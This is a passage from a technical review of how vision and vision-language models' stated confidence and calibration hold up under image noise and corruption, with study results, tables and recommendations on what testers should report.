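*Know What You do Not Know* compared stated confidence with accuracy for GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024. On 36 easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy at every severity level of Gaussian noise, and the gap tended to widen as the noise increased. A straight line fitted to each model's six expected calibration error (ECE) values explained 93% of the variance for Gemini, 88% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4V. These percentages don't measure how fast calibration worsened.

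The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly damaged. The study excluded refusals when calculating accuracy and confidence, which is reasonable because a refusal is better than a confident mistake. But the scores for different noise levels and models then cover different sets of questions, so a report also needs the refusal rate at each level.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared both kinds of confidence on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. The low-light test darkened the photographs and added Gaussian noise. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level.

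| Images | Accuracy | Separation by stated confidence | Separation by token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Low light, level 2 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, level 3 | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

At level 3, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but stated confidence had fallen by only 0.03 and token probability by 0.06. The test can't separate the effects of noise and darkness. The clean row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 99% accuracy on 100 images means only one wrong answer. The level 2 row is based on about eight wrong answers.

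Ferdous uses these results to argue that a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for spotting errors. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A noise sweep should therefore report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as ECE, and give the number of wrong answers used to measure that separation.

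Temperature scaling failed here in the same way as for EVA. The model was slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which reduced clean ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On low-light images at level 3, the same temperature raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. If right and wrong are treated as the only two outcomes, T = 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.87 to 0.98, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in ECE.

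*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. As noise increased in the parts of images that held the key evidence, accuracy fell sharply while mean confidence stayed almost constant.

Some systems give a set of possible classes instead of one class with a percentage. The developer sets a threshold on calibration images so that the sets contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested such sets on ImageNet-C with three families of models that match images to captions. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the sets from one family, SigLIP, contained the true class only 53% of the time. The average set also grew to between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the family. At each noise intensity, the tester should report both the share of sets that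 contain the true class and the average set size.

### Two retinal models with the same clean calibration

Like accuracy, calibration under new conditions can depend on the training seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera, and the test also included a fifth type.

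The researchers plotted the actual frequency of disease against the predicted probability for two of the ten models, separately for each camera type. The two models' curves were nearly identical for all four familiar types but clearly different for the new one. A developer who checked calibration only on familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The comparison shows only two of the ten models, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The new camera type also had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test set. A formal test found that the models' ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more on the new camera than sample size would explain (p = 0.007), but the test didn't cover calibration.

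A new camera changes more than noise, so the size of the effect may differ in a noise sweep, but the same precaution applies. As with accuracy, the tester should compute ECE and mean confidence separately for each training run and report their spread. Averaging the runs' probabilities first would measure an ensemble instead.

### Probabilities beside class stability

ImageNet-P's scores ignore the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Dietterich give differences in calibration between models as the reason.

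Scores based on changes in probability can misrank models, because temperature scaling alters those changes without altering any decisions. Suppose there are two classes and noise lowers a classifier's probability for its predicted class from 0.98 to 0.90. In a copy of the classifier with temperature T = 2, the same probability would fall from 0.875 to 0.75. The copy makes the same decision on every image, but the score would rank it as less stable because its probability drops by 0.125 instead of 0.08.

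This is a good reason not to rank models by such changes, but not a reason to leave probabilities out of a report. Under weak noise, very few predictions flip, while the probabilities change on almost every image, so they can show an effect sooner. They also show what kind of flip a user would face:

| | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Class stays the same** | The noise has little visible effect | The prediction may be close to flipping |
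| **Class changes** | The user gets no warning | A confidence threshold could catch the change |

Accuracy and calibration can also worsen by different amounts. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models under corruption and compared the drop in their ability to separate the classes with the worsening of their calibration. The correlation between the two was 0.63 across 43 combinations, so one explains only about 40% of the variation in the other. For one model on retinal photographs, corruption raised ECE by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case.

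If a system passes images it is uncertain about to a person, the tester should apply the system's actual confidence threshold at every noise intensity. The tester can then report the share of images the system keeps and its accuracy on them. In the satellite test by Lehmann and colleagues, the models kept nearly all the images under the heaviest cloud, when their average accuracy was only 15%.
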